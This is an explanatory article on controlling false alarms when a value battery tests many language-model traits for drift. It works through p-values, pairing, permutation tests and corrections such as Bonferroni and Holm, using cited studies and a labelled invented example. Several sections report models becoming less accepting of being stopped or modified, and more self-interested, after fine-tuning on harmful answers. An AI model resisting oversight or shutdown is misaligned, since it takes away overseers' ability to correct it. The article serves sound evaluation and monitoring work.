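# Controlling false alarms when testing AI models for drift on many values

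## Why testing many values at once produces false alarms

A value battery is a fixed set of questions that scores a language model on many traits, with separate questions for each trait. A trait is a value or disposition, such as acceptance of human oversight, fairness, or deference to the user. Developers and outside evaluators run the same battery before and after an update and compare the scores to find which traits have drifted. Drift is a real change in a model's score on a trait between two versions or two dates.

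Scores also vary when the model hasn't changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question differently on two runs, and evaluators measure each trait with a limited number of questions. Testing forty traits therefore produces forty differences, most of them small, and the evaluator has to decide which reflect real changes. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. John Tukey and Henry Scheffé did much of the early work on it in the 1950s, and the field grew quickly in the 1990s, when geneticists began measuring thousands of genes in one experiment. Evaluators of AI models face the same problem on a smaller scale.

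### How a battery measures values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built a set of test prompts to track a model's values through post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They started with PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. They reworded the prompts as questions, discarded the purely factual ones, and kept 550, with fifty in each of eleven categories. Each category serves as a trait, and the categories include abortion, immigration, climate change, the death penalty, religion and work.

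The model under test answers every question five times. A second model, GPT-4o, assigns probabilities to each answer supporting the topic, opposing it, or staying neutral. Averaging these probabilities over the five answers and then over the fifty questions gives three numbers per category, which add up to one. "Drift magnitude" is the later number minus the earlier one. If the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration goes from 0.40 to 0.78, the drift magnitude for neutrality is 0.38. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

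Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, produced the largest movements with widely used training datasets. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 series on two datasets. WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised neutrality in all eleven categories for all four models, by 0.10 to 0.76. In the smallest Llama model, neutrality rose by 0.73 on abortion, 0.38 on immigration and 0.14 on race. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, had much smaller effects. It raised the same model's support for immigration by 0.15, and no stance on family values moved by more than 0.03.

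Preference optimization, which usually comes next, trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues found "minimal to no value drift" with two standard datasets, although support for action on climate change rose by 0.27 in one of their comparisons. When they wrote new pairs whose answers took opposite sides, one algorithm raised support for immigration by 0.53 and another left it unchanged.

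A shift of 0.73 is so large that it hardly needs a statistical test, but a shift of 0.03 or 0.10 does, because the size of a shift alone doesn't show how far the score would have moved by chance.

### Testing one trait

A hypothesis test compares the observed difference with the differences that chance would produce. The null hypothesis is that a given trait has not changed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the trait has not changed. An evaluator chooses a threshold in advance, conventionally 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. A flag is the resulting report that the trait has drifted.

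Such a test can report drift on a trait that has not changed (a false flag) or fail to flag a real change (a missed drift). Power is the probability of flagging a trait that has really drifted, so a test with 80% power misses one real drift in five. For a given amount of data, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. If a drift is just large enough for 80% power at the 5% threshold, making the threshold forty times stricter, at 0.125%, reduces the power to about a third. Asking more questions per trait is the way to reduce both errors together.

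A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the trait has not changed, so it cannot be read as the probability that this assumption is true. Suppose a battery covers forty traits, every test has 80% power, and the threshold is 5%. If ten traits have really drifted, the evaluator can expect eight true flags and 1.5 false ones, so roughly one flag in six is wrong. If only two have drifted, the evaluator can expect 1.6 true flags and 1.9 false ones at the same threshold, so more than half of the flags are wrong. A small p-value also does not show that a drift matters, because a battery with enough questions will detect trivial changes.

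### Testing forty traits

When a trait has not changed, a well-made test gives a p-value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 one time in twenty. That risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one test, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of traits tested.

If an evaluator tests forty traits after an update that changed none of them, and the tests are independent with a 5% false-positive rate each, the expected number of false flags is 40 × 0.05 = 2. The chance of no false flags is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%. The chance of three or more is about a third.

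The average of two false flags holds however the tests are related, because expected values add even when tests are correlated. The 87% chance of at least one false flag assumes that the tests are independent, but traits in a value battery tend to move together, and scores that share a scoring model can share its errors. If all forty tests were perfectly correlated, there would be a 5% chance of forty false flags and a 95% chance of none, which still averages two. Most real batteries lie between these extremes, so the chance of at least one false flag is lower than 87%, but false flags are more likely to occur in clusters. These clusters can be mistaken for real drift, because several related traits moving in the same direction look like corroboration.

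Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate this background movement in *The Moving Target*. They tested successive releases of four open models on benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias, toxicity and refusal, which are similar to those in a value battery. Across forty comparisons, from five benchmarks and two updates per model, the average absolute change was 8.0 percentage points. When they simulated scores with no drift, the average change was still 2.2 points. Some of the real changes were smaller than that, such as the change from 50.8% to 51.2% on truthfulness between one Mistral model and its successor. Others were much larger, such as Qwen's jump from 40.7% to 65.0% on a bias benchmark.

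Fan and colleagues avoided most of the multiple testing problem by naming one primary question in advance, whether the forty changes were large on average, and labelling everything else exploratory. They also did not convert the comparison into a p-value, because their simulation ignored the reuse of the same questions across releases and the correlation between different wordings of a prompt. Their result is good evidence that scores changed in at least one of the forty comparisons, but it does not identify which scores changed, although that is the purpose of a value battery.

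Correcting for even a handful of tests can change a conclusion. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) describes a pilot study of how models diverge when they work from the same stored memory. It involved six tests, covering factual and emotional drift for three pairs of conditions. The smallest p-value was 0.010 and the next was 0.103. On its own, 0.010 would pass the 5% threshold. But if there were no real differences, the smallest p-value among six independent tests would be 0.010 or lower about 5.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶), compared with 1% for a single test. The pilot applied three standard corrections, Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg, which all require stronger evidence when there are more tests, and no result remained significant under any of them.

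In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, ranges that would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, but they give no p-values and do not correct for the number of comparisons. Four models, two fine-tuning datasets and eleven categories make 88 comparisons, before counting the three stances separately or adding the preference optimization runs. The 95% applies to each interval by itself, so four or five of the 88 would be expected to miss the true value.

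This barely weakens the paper's main finding. Neutrality rose in all 44 combinations of model and category after training on WildChat, which chance would not plausibly produce. The rises were also large. With fifty questions per category, the standard error of a difference between two independent average probabilities (the typical size of its chance variation) is at most about 0.10, and the rise of 0.73 on abortion is more than seven times that. But many of the shifts after training on Alpaca are below 0.10, and identifying which categories moved would require testing each one and correcting for the number of tests.

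### Three ways to count false flags

To allow for the number of tests, an evaluator first has to choose which error rate to limit. That rate is defined over a family, the set of tests it covers. The obvious family for a battery is the tests of all its traits, but other choices are possible and change the result. Let R be the number of flags the evaluator sees in the family, and V the unknown number of those that are false.

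The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false flag in the family, P(V ≥ 1). Controlling it is appropriate when a single false flag could cause a wrong decision, such as blocking a release because a safety trait appears to have drifted.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/R, the share of flags that are false, with V/R counted as zero when there are no flags. It is suitable for choosing which traits to investigate further, because a few wasted follow-ups are acceptable if most are worthwhile.

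The expected number of false flags is the average of V over many repetitions of the battery. It is useful for planning routine monitoring, where each flag takes a reviewer about the same time to check.

If a battery of tests raises twelve flags and two are false, it fails the familywise standard, which counts even one false flag as a failure. But only one in six of its flags is false, a share many teams would accept for a list of leads. If the battery had raised only the two false flags, it would still fail the familywise standard, but its share of false flags would be 100%.

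When no trait has changed, every flag is false, so the share of false flags is one if there are any flags and zero otherwise. The FDR and the FWER are then equal, both 87% in the calculation above. When some traits have drifted, the FDR is generally lower than the FWER. A method that holds the FDR at 5% can therefore flag more traits than one that holds the FWER at 5%, and it gains power by allowing more false flags.

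### The forty-trait example

The table below gives invented results from testing a model on forty traits before and after an update, so that the methods that follow can be compared on the same data. The traits fall into eight groups of five. Two of the groups contain the ten safety-critical traits: oversight acceptance (the model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) and harm refusal (its willingness to turn down dangerous requests).

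| Group (five traits each) | p-values below 0.05 | Flags without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight acceptance (safety-critical) | 0.0024, 0.0085, 0.016, 0.0195 | 4 |
| Harm refusal (safety-critical) | none | 0 |
| Social and political stance | 0.0002, 0.0011, 0.0013, 0.0065 | 4 |
| Deference to the user | 0.0071, 0.031 | 2 |
| Fairness | 0.043 | 1 |
| Care for others | 0.048 | 1 |
| Tradition | none | 0 |
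| Achievement | none | 0 |
| All forty traits | 12 p-values | 12 |

The 28 p-values not listed all exceed 0.30. In real results, about a quarter of unchanged traits would have p-values between 0.05 and 0.30. The example leaves that range empty so that only twelve traits are in dispute.

Testing each of the forty traits at 5% without correction gives twelve flags. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, twelve or more flags would appear less than once in two million batteries of tests, so some of these drifts are almost certainly real, though probably not all. If thirty of the traits were unchanged, we would expect one or two false flags among the twelve.

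The count alone doesn't show which flags are false. The flags for fairness and care for others have the weakest evidence, with p-values of 0.043 and 0.048, but a false flag can have a much smaller p-value. An evaluator would least want to make a mistake about the oversight flags, either by dismissing a real change or by reporting a false one. But the three smallest p-values all belong to social and political stance, and as the threshold gets stricter, every oversight flag disappears before those three do.

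## Getting a trustworthy p-value for each value

A correction for multiple testing takes a list of p-values and sets how small each must be to be flagged. It uses nothing else from the evaluation, so it cannot fix errors in the p-values themselves. If they are too small, false alarms will remain after the correction.

When a p-value can't be trusted, the usual cause is a standard error that leaves out some of the noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) calculates standard errors that allow for the choice of scoring model and the wording of its instructions, which evaluators often ignore. In applications to safety and ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller. Suppose an evaluator tests forty unchanged traits with standard errors that are 53% too small. At the 5% threshold, each trait has about a 36%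 chance of a false flag. Dividing the threshold by forty, to 0.125%, still leaves each with about a 13% chance, or about five false flags in forty tests. When the same scoring model marks two versions of a model, some of its errors cancel, but the same arithmetic applies to any noise that the standard error omits.

### One trait, step by step

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures acceptance of oversight with 30 questions about being stopped or modified, each worded six ways, for a total of 180 prompts. The earlier and later versions of a model answer all 180 under the same settings. A separate language model labels each answer as aligned or not, counting only unconditional acceptance as aligned. The evaluator subtracts the earlier version's score from the later one's on every prompt, then averages the six differences for each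 question. The mean of these 30 averages is the estimated drift.

Subtracting question by question removes noise that the two versions share. Some questions draw an aligned answer from nearly any model and others seldom do, and a comparison of two overall averages treats that spread as noise. With n questions and scores A and B, the variance of the mean difference is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n,

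so it falls as the scores become more closely correlated. If both scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the mean difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing wherever possible, since scores are likely to be positively correlated even across unrelated models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that pairing and averaging over repeated answers can together reveal differences several times smaller.

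The six wordings of a question are not six independent pieces of evidence, because an update that raises the score on some questions and lowers it on others tends to move the wordings of each question together, even if the trait's average stays the same. Miller found that treating related questions as a cluster made the standard error 1.9 times larger on a mathematics benchmark that repeats each question in several languages, and three times larger on a reading test with many questions per passage. In Kaplan's comparisons, the correlation between wordings multiplied the variance by up to three where drift was large, but had no such effect in a comparison without detectable drift. If an evaluator ignored a threefold increase in variance, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would have a real rate of about 26%.

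The evaluator therefore treats each question as a single unit when estimating how far the mean could move by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes one way to do this, the sign-flip permutation test, in a software library for comparing models. If the update changed nothing, each question's difference was as likely to be positive as negative. The program flips the signs of a random selection of the 30 differences, recalculates the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is essentially the share of these means at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

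The number of questions limits how small this p-value can be. With n questions there are 2ⁿ patterns of signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. With five questions, the p-value can't fall below 6.25%, even if all five moved the same way. Reaching 0.125% takes at least eleven questions. Kaplan points out that a well-known misalignment test by Betley and colleagues has only eight questions, however many answers a researcher collects to each. Its smallest possible p-value under this method is 0.78%.

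The other common method is the bootstrap, which Kaplan used. The program draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and includes all the answers to each question drawn. It then recalculates the mean difference, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval, and an interval that excludes zero corresponds roughly to a p-value below 0.05.

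Asking each question several times also reduces noise, but only the part that comes from random answers. Miller separates this variance from the variance due to the choice of questions. In an example where random answers contribute twice as much variance as the choice of questions, four answers per question halve the total, and no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it. Repeats should do more for a drift test, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between questions. In the six comparisons for which Kaplan breaks down the noise, the models' randomness accounted for 73–96% of it and the scoring model for 2–16%. Miller advises against eliminating this randomness by making the model always choose its most probable word, since that changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

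### P-values from too few samples

A permutation test can also go wrong if the evaluator runs too few shuffles and uses the wrong formula for the p-value. Suppose b of m shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Many programs report b/m, which can be zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains that the valid formula is (b + 1)/(m + 1), which in effect counts the real result as one more shuffle. The paper gives an example with 30,000 genes, none of them active, and 1,000 shuffles per gene. About 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero, and they will stay significant after any correction, at any threshold.

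With 100 shuffles per trait, an unchanged trait has a 1 in 101 chance of a false zero. Across forty independent tests of unchanged traits, the chance of at least one false zero is about 33%, however strict the correction. With the valid formula, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so no trait could reach a threshold of 0.00125. Reaching that threshold takes at least 799 shuffles, and reproducing the smallest p-value in the forty-trait example, 0.0002, takes 4,999. Shuffles reuse answers the evaluator already has, so there is little reason to run fewer than 10,000.

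Fresh runs of a model cost more, so an evaluator who uses them to estimate chance variation may have only a few. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) simulates this situation with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), the standard method for limiting the share of flags that are false. With few samples per test, BH substantially overshot its 10% target. The size of the excess is hard to interpret because Perets and Mannor judged the flags against those of a reference method that used the exact p-values, and that method can miss real effects. If the tests are independent and the evaluator uses the valid formula, BH keeps its guarantee with any number of samples, but it may lose all its power. Perets and Mannor also studied 805 prompts with six samples each. The smallest valid p-value in that case is 1/7, or about 0.14, so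 BH could not have flagged anything at any usual target.

### Testing a model against itself

An evaluator can check the whole procedure by running it on a model that has not changed. Kaplan did this with two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which doesn't. Besides oversight, the study covered self-interest (whether a model declines resources and powers its task doesn't require), also with 30 questions in six wordings. It tested refusal of harmful requests with 35 single questions. To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers from none to all. The baseline was the version trained only on correct answers, which made it possible to separate the effect of harmful content from that of further training.

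Every version answered every prompt twice. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so the true difference between them is zero, and any bias in the scoring model affects both equally. Across 40 versions and settings, the 95% intervals excluded zero twice for self-interest, once for oversight and never for harmful requests. Chance alone would produce about two exclusions per trait. Forty comparisons are too few to verify the error rate for a single trait, since a test with a 10% false alarm rate would still give two or fewer false alarms about a fifth of the time. The combined result for the three traits, three exclusions in 120 comparisons, is stronger evidence that the intervals are not too narrow.

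The check comes from research on making models cheaper to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) added a second control, in which a small model drafts the text and the full model accepts or replaces each piece under a rule that leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Any difference found with this control must come from chance or a fault in the code. During development, it exposed two faults that would have looked like changes in quality.

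Two sets of answers from one session cannot reveal differences between sessions. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on a later server instance, its self-interest score was 2.8 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.6 points. A standard test would have flagged this as drift, even though the model's weights were identical. Most of the gap disappeared when Kaplan excluded answers based on a misreading of the question, so the way those answers were scored may be partly responsible. Hardware can also change a model's output directly. In the earlier study, a model set to choose its most probable word each time produced different text on two machines after a few hundred tokens (word fragments), because the machines added numbers in a different order. The simplest protection is to run both versions on the same server in the same session. If the old scores are months old, the evaluator should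 run the old version again.

### What a test can detect and what it can rule out

An unflagged trait may have drifted by less than the test can detect. Kaplan reports the smallest drift that each comparison would detect 80% of the time at the 5% threshold, which is 2.8 standard errors.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful answers against none | 3.2 points | 5.7 | 14.7 |
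| Qwen without reasoning, 25% harmful answers against none | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, correct answers only against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest prompts, so its scores varied little and small changes were easier to detect. Llama's rate was about 63%, so its scores could vary much more by chance. The harmful-request test is the least sensitive because it has only 35 prompts.

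These figures assume a single test. Testing forty traits at a threshold of 0.125% each raises the smallest detectable drift by about 45%, from 3.2 points to 4.6 and from 10.8 to 15.7. Restoring the original sensitivity would take roughly twice as many questions per trait.

For comparisons without detectable drift, Kaplan gives an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers differed from the baseline by −1.2 points on self-interest. The interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. A second model trained on the same data had a bound of 4.3. For Llama after training on correct answers, the bound was 8.6, so the test could not exclude a sizeable drift. Kaplan calculated the bounds after seeing the data and compared them with a 5-point reference range that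 had not been set in advance as a formal criterion. The bounds for Qwen at 75% also leave out variation of up to 3 points between server instances, which matters because the two versions ran on different instances.

A bound applies only to the settings used in the test. When Kaplan switched Qwen's reasoning off, the version trained on 75% harmful answers scored 30 points below the baseline on self-interest, and the version trained on 100% scored 43 points below. With reasoning on, the drop was not detectable until 90% of the answers were harmful, and at 100% it was only 12 points. Testing only with reasoning on could have given a valid p-value and still missed most of the training's effect.

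Kaplan reports dozens of 95% intervals without correcting for multiple comparisons. The largest effects, such as the 43-point drop of more than seven standard errors, would survive any reasonable correction, but some of the smaller ones would not. For example, training on risky financial advice lowered Qwen's self-interest score by 6.1 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 10.8, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. That result also depended on how Kaplan treated answers based on a misreading of the question.

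### Retesting on fresh questions

Kaplan had chosen self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run that covered seven traits with 47 questions. The score over all seven fell by 2.6 points after harmful training, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so there was no detectable overall change. But self-interest fell by about 18 points and oversight by about 16, although the fall in oversight was borderline. An average over traits is a poor screen for this kind of drift, because five traits that stay level or rise can mask large falls in the other two.

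Reporting the p-values of the two largest changes out of seven would have been misleading, because the largest of several noisy results is probably due partly to luck. Kaplan wrote new questions for both traits and tested them again. The fall in self-interest shrank from about 18 points to 12, with an interval from 8 to 17, as effects selected for their size usually do. With reasoning on, oversight fell by only about 3 points, and not reliably. The selection does not bias the new p-values, because the retest used none of the questions that suggested the two traits.

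### An audit that could not pair its answers

Testing each trait this way requires a record of the answer to every question. Fan and colleagues asked successive releases of four open models the same 200 questions per benchmark, in three wordings, and found an average change of 8.0 points. But they kept only the number of correct answers for each benchmark, so they could no longer match answers across releases.

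They built their no-drift reference from the totals instead. For each model line, benchmark and wording, they pooled the correct answers from all three releases into one rate, as if the model had never changed. They then simulated new totals for each release at that rate, averaged the three wordings, and took the mean of the forty absolute changes. In 5,000 repetitions, only one in a thousand of these means exceeded 3.3 points.

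Treating the wordings as independent probably makes the reference too low, and ignoring the reuse of questions makes it too high. Even if the three wordings were completely redundant, a rough calculation for 200 questions with a success rate near 50% gives an average chance difference of about 4 points, half of what Fan and colleagues observed. Their conclusion that scores moved between releases is therefore safe for these 200-question samples. It is less clear how far it extends to the standard benchmarks, because four of the five were modified versions. The forty changes are also not independent, since the middle release of each line appears in two comparisons. An evaluator who wants to know which of the forty scores moved would have to run the models again. Fan and colleagues have since changed their software to store individual answers.

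### One release or one kind of update

An evaluator can use a p-value to test whether two particular sets of weights behave differently, or whether a kind of update tends to cause drift. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the first test. The two versions are fixed in that case, so the chance variation comes from the questions and the answers. The second test is for choosing a training method, and it requires repeating the training because the same method can produce different models from different random starting points.

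Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, drew this distinction for BERT, an earlier Google language model. They trained 25 copies that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples both the training runs and the test questions, so the interval reflects both kinds of variation. To study a change in training, a researcher applies it to each copy and compares the result with the unmodified copy. Adding more questions cannot make up for too few runs. In a sign-flip test with training runs as the units, three runs that all move the same way give a p-value of 0.25, and at least six such runs are needed to get below 0.05.

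Kaplan repeated the training in three cases. The two versions of Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers drifted by 1.2 and 2.3 points on self-interest, and the two trained on 100% drifted by 12.1 and 12.4. The two versions of Llama trained on 100% drifted by 30.6 and 25.3. The effect of fully harmful training is much larger than the difference within any pair, but three pairs are too few to estimate how much training runs usually vary. Kaplan also measured each trait from the models' internal activity. Repeating the training changed some of these measurements by about 20% of the full effect, while resampling the test prompts changed them by only 1–3%. Error bars based on the prompts alone would therefore have greatly overstated the precision of those measurements.

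It is simpler to count a change only if it recurs in every run. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas and measured 101 features of its style, such as how often it wrote "must" or "should". They compared its answers from the first and second passes through the dilemmas, resampled whole dilemmas, and applied BH. In all three training runs, 58 of the features changed in the same direction.

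Such a rule excludes most flukes but also reduces power. If each run has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and the runs are independent, all three will detect it only about half the time. The three runs also used different recipes. One used the standard method, another also applied the reward to the model's private reasoning, and the third used machine-written dilemmas instead of ones from novels. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each configuration once, so their intervals cover variation between dilemmas but not between training runs. The 58 features are good evidence of a change that doesn't depend on one exact recipe. But when a feature changed in one run and not in another, we can't tell whether the difference came from the recipe or from random variation between training runs.

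The forty-trait example compares one model before and after a single update. A flag on an oversight trait would be a reason to examine that release, but showing that the training method caused the change would require more training runs.

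## Controlling the chance of any false flag

The simplest way to limit the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false flag, is to make every test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate, α, by the number of tests, m, and flags each trait whose p-value is at most α/m. For forty traits and a permitted error rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.05/40 = 0.00125. In the forty-trait example, the correction flags two traits, with p-values of 0.0002 and 0.0011, but not the next, whose p-value of 0.0013 is slightly above the threshold.

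The proof takes one line. Suppose m₀ of the m traits have not changed. Each of these has a p-value of α/m or less with probability at most α/m. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(V ≥ 1) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

The argument requires only valid p-values, so it holds however the tests are related and however many traits have drifted. The same sum also limits the expected number of false flags to 0.05 per battery. Evaluators can set unequal thresholds, giving safety-critical traits a larger share of the 5%, as long as they fix the split before anyone sees the results.

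With forty independent tests of unchanged traits, Bonferroni's familywise error rate is 4.9%, so it is barely stricter than the 5% limit requires, despite its reputation for being too strict. It is stricter than necessary when many traits have really drifted, because the number of unchanged traits, m₀, is then well below the number of tests, m. It is also too strict when the tests are strongly correlated. If all forty tests were perfectly correlated, the rate would be only 0.125%. Holm's procedure removes some of the excess strictness in the first case, and permutation methods remove some in the second.

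### Holm and Hochberg

Holm's procedure relaxes the threshold after each flag:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger, stop without flagging anything.
3. Otherwise flag that trait and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after with α/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold.

*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) explains why the relaxation is safe. Each step has to control the error only in cases where every earlier flag was correct. If an earlier flag was false, the family already contains an error, and another one can't raise the familywise rate. If every earlier flag was correct, the flagged traits can't produce false flags, so the correction only has to cover the remaining tests. Holm therefore needs no more assumptions than Bonferroni and never flags fewer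 traits. Bonferroni's remaining advantages are that it limits the expected number of false flags and is easy to match with confidence intervals.

Hochberg's procedure uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. It compares the largest p-value with α, the next largest with α/2, and so on until a p-value is at or below its threshold. It then flags that trait and every trait with a smaller p-value. For two traits with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04 and α = 0.05, Hochberg's procedure flags both because 0.04 is below 0.05, while Holm's flags neither because 0.03 is above 0.025.

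| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm and Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00125 | 0.00128 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.00125 | 0.00132 |
| 4 | 0.0024 | 0.00125 | 0.00135 |
| 5 | 0.0065 | 0.00125 | 0.00139 |
| 12 | 0.048 | 0.00125 | 0.00172 |
| 40 | above 0.30 | 0.00125 | 0.05 |

In the forty-trait example, Holm flags the three traits with the smallest p-values and stops at the fourth, whose p-value of 0.0024 exceeds the threshold of 0.00135. Hochberg starts from the largest p-value, finds 37 that are too large, and flags the same three traits, all of which concern social and political stance. The fourth trait is the strongest oversight result, and Holm would flag it only if the evaluator accepted a familywise error rate of at least 8.9% (37 × 0.0024).

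Hochberg's extra power depends on how the tests are related. *Generalizing Simes' test and Hochberg's stepup procedure* (2008) says that the first proof covered independent p-values and later ones covered positive dependence. *A minimally adaptive Support Line procedure* (2026) gives the usual form of that condition, which is roughly that a small p-value on one unchanged trait must not make large p-values on the others more likely. One-sided tests of traits that trade off can violate this condition, for example when the shares of supporting, opposing and neutral answers must add up to one.

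Hochberg can also be very conservative when the condition holds. *On Asymptotic Behaviors of Stepwise Multiple Testing Procedures* (2022) proves that if every pair of normally distributed test statistics has the same positive correlation, Hochberg's familywise error rate approaches zero as the number of tests grows. Hochberg gains nothing over Holm in the forty-trait example and requires stronger assumptions, so Holm is the better default.

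### Two results near the threshold

In the *Memory Canonicalization* pilot, three models handled the emotional content of 86 stored memories more consistently after the memories were rewritten to state conditions and emotions explicitly. Consistency rose by 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1. The p-value for this result, 0.010, was the smallest of six, but it was still above 0.05/6 = 0.0083, the threshold that both Bonferroni and Holm apply to the smallest p-value.

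The p-value of 0.010 came from a paired t-test. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave 0.006 for the same comparison, which would have passed both corrections. *Memory Canonicalization* corrects only the t-test results, and its analysis plan was not registered in advance. Choosing the Wilcoxon result after seeing both would have added a comparison that the correction did not count. The effect is worth retesting, but the evidence for it is weak.

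*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a similar case among six open models. The models answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark covering 14 subjects, and scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Of the fifteen pairs of models, five differed significantly at the 5% threshold without correction, and three still differed after Bonferroni or Holm correction.

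Mandujano Reyes then analysed the scores with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the differences between models while allowing for variation between subjects and questions. One of the three surviving pairs now had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0033. Holm's method would still have flagged it, since its third threshold is 0.05/13, or 0.0038. Whether this pair is flagged therefore depends on both the statistical model and the correction, which is a good reason to choose both in advance and to report the p-value with the result.

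### Closed testing

Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with an omnibus test, a single test of whether the models differ at all. In 2,000 simulations of four equally good models, the omnibus test raised a false alarm 5.2% of the time. Testing the six pairs of models without correction produced at least one false alarm in 19.2% of simulations, and a Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%.

A significant omnibus test doesn't make it safe to test individual traits without correction. If one trait in forty has drifted strongly, the omnibus test will detect that something changed. If the tests of the other 39 traits are independent and uncorrected, they will produce at least one false flag about 86% of the time. Mandujano Reyes therefore recommends corrected tests after the omnibus one.

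Closed testing extends the omnibus test to every combination of traits. Three traits, A, B and C, form seven combinations: A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. The null hypothesis for a combination is that none of its traits has changed. The evaluator tests all seven at 5% and flags a trait only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every combination that contains it. To flag A, the evaluator must reject the null hypotheses for A, AB, AC and ABC.

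This controls the familywise error rate because one of the combinations contains exactly the traits that have not changed. Its null hypothesis is true, so the evaluator rejects it with probability at most 5%. The evaluator can flag an unchanged trait only after rejecting that hypothesis, so the chance of any false flag is also at most 5%.

Suppose the p-values are 0.010 for A, 0.020 for B and 0.30 for C. The evaluator can test each combination with Bonferroni by comparing its smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of traits in the combination.

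| Combination | Smallest p-value | Threshold | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.010 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| AB | 0.010 | 0.025 | Yes |
| AC | 0.010 | 0.025 | Yes |
| BC | 0.020 | 0.025 | Yes |
| A | 0.010 | 0.05 | Yes |
| B | 0.020 | 0.05 | Yes |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | No |

The evaluator flags A and B. Bonferroni on its own would have flagged only A, because 0.020 exceeds 0.0167.

Holm's method reaches the same answer with three comparisons, at thresholds of 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05. Once ABC is rejected because of A's p-value, every smaller combination containing A is rejected too, because its threshold is higher. Of the remaining combinations that contain B, BC has the lowest threshold, 0.05/2. Once BC is also rejected, the only combination left is C alone, with a threshold of 0.05. With forty traits, Holm's method replaces tests of about 1.1 trillion combinations with at most forty comparisons.

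Other tests of the combinations lead to other procedures. Hochberg's procedure is a shortcut based on Simes's test, which considers all the p-values, not only the smallest. The guarantee of Simes's test depends on how the p-values are related, so the guarantee of Hochberg's procedure does too.

### Using the correlation between traits

Bonferroni and Holm see only a list of p-values, so they have to allow for the worst possible relationship between tests. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, points out that permutation methods can be much more powerful because they adapt to the dependence in the data. The max-T method does this by estimating how large the biggest of the forty results would be by chance:

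1. For each trait, divide the average difference between versions by its standard error and ignore the sign.
2. For each question, decide at random whether to swap the labels "before" and "after", and apply the same swap to every trait scored on that question.
3. Recalculate the forty statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold for every trait.

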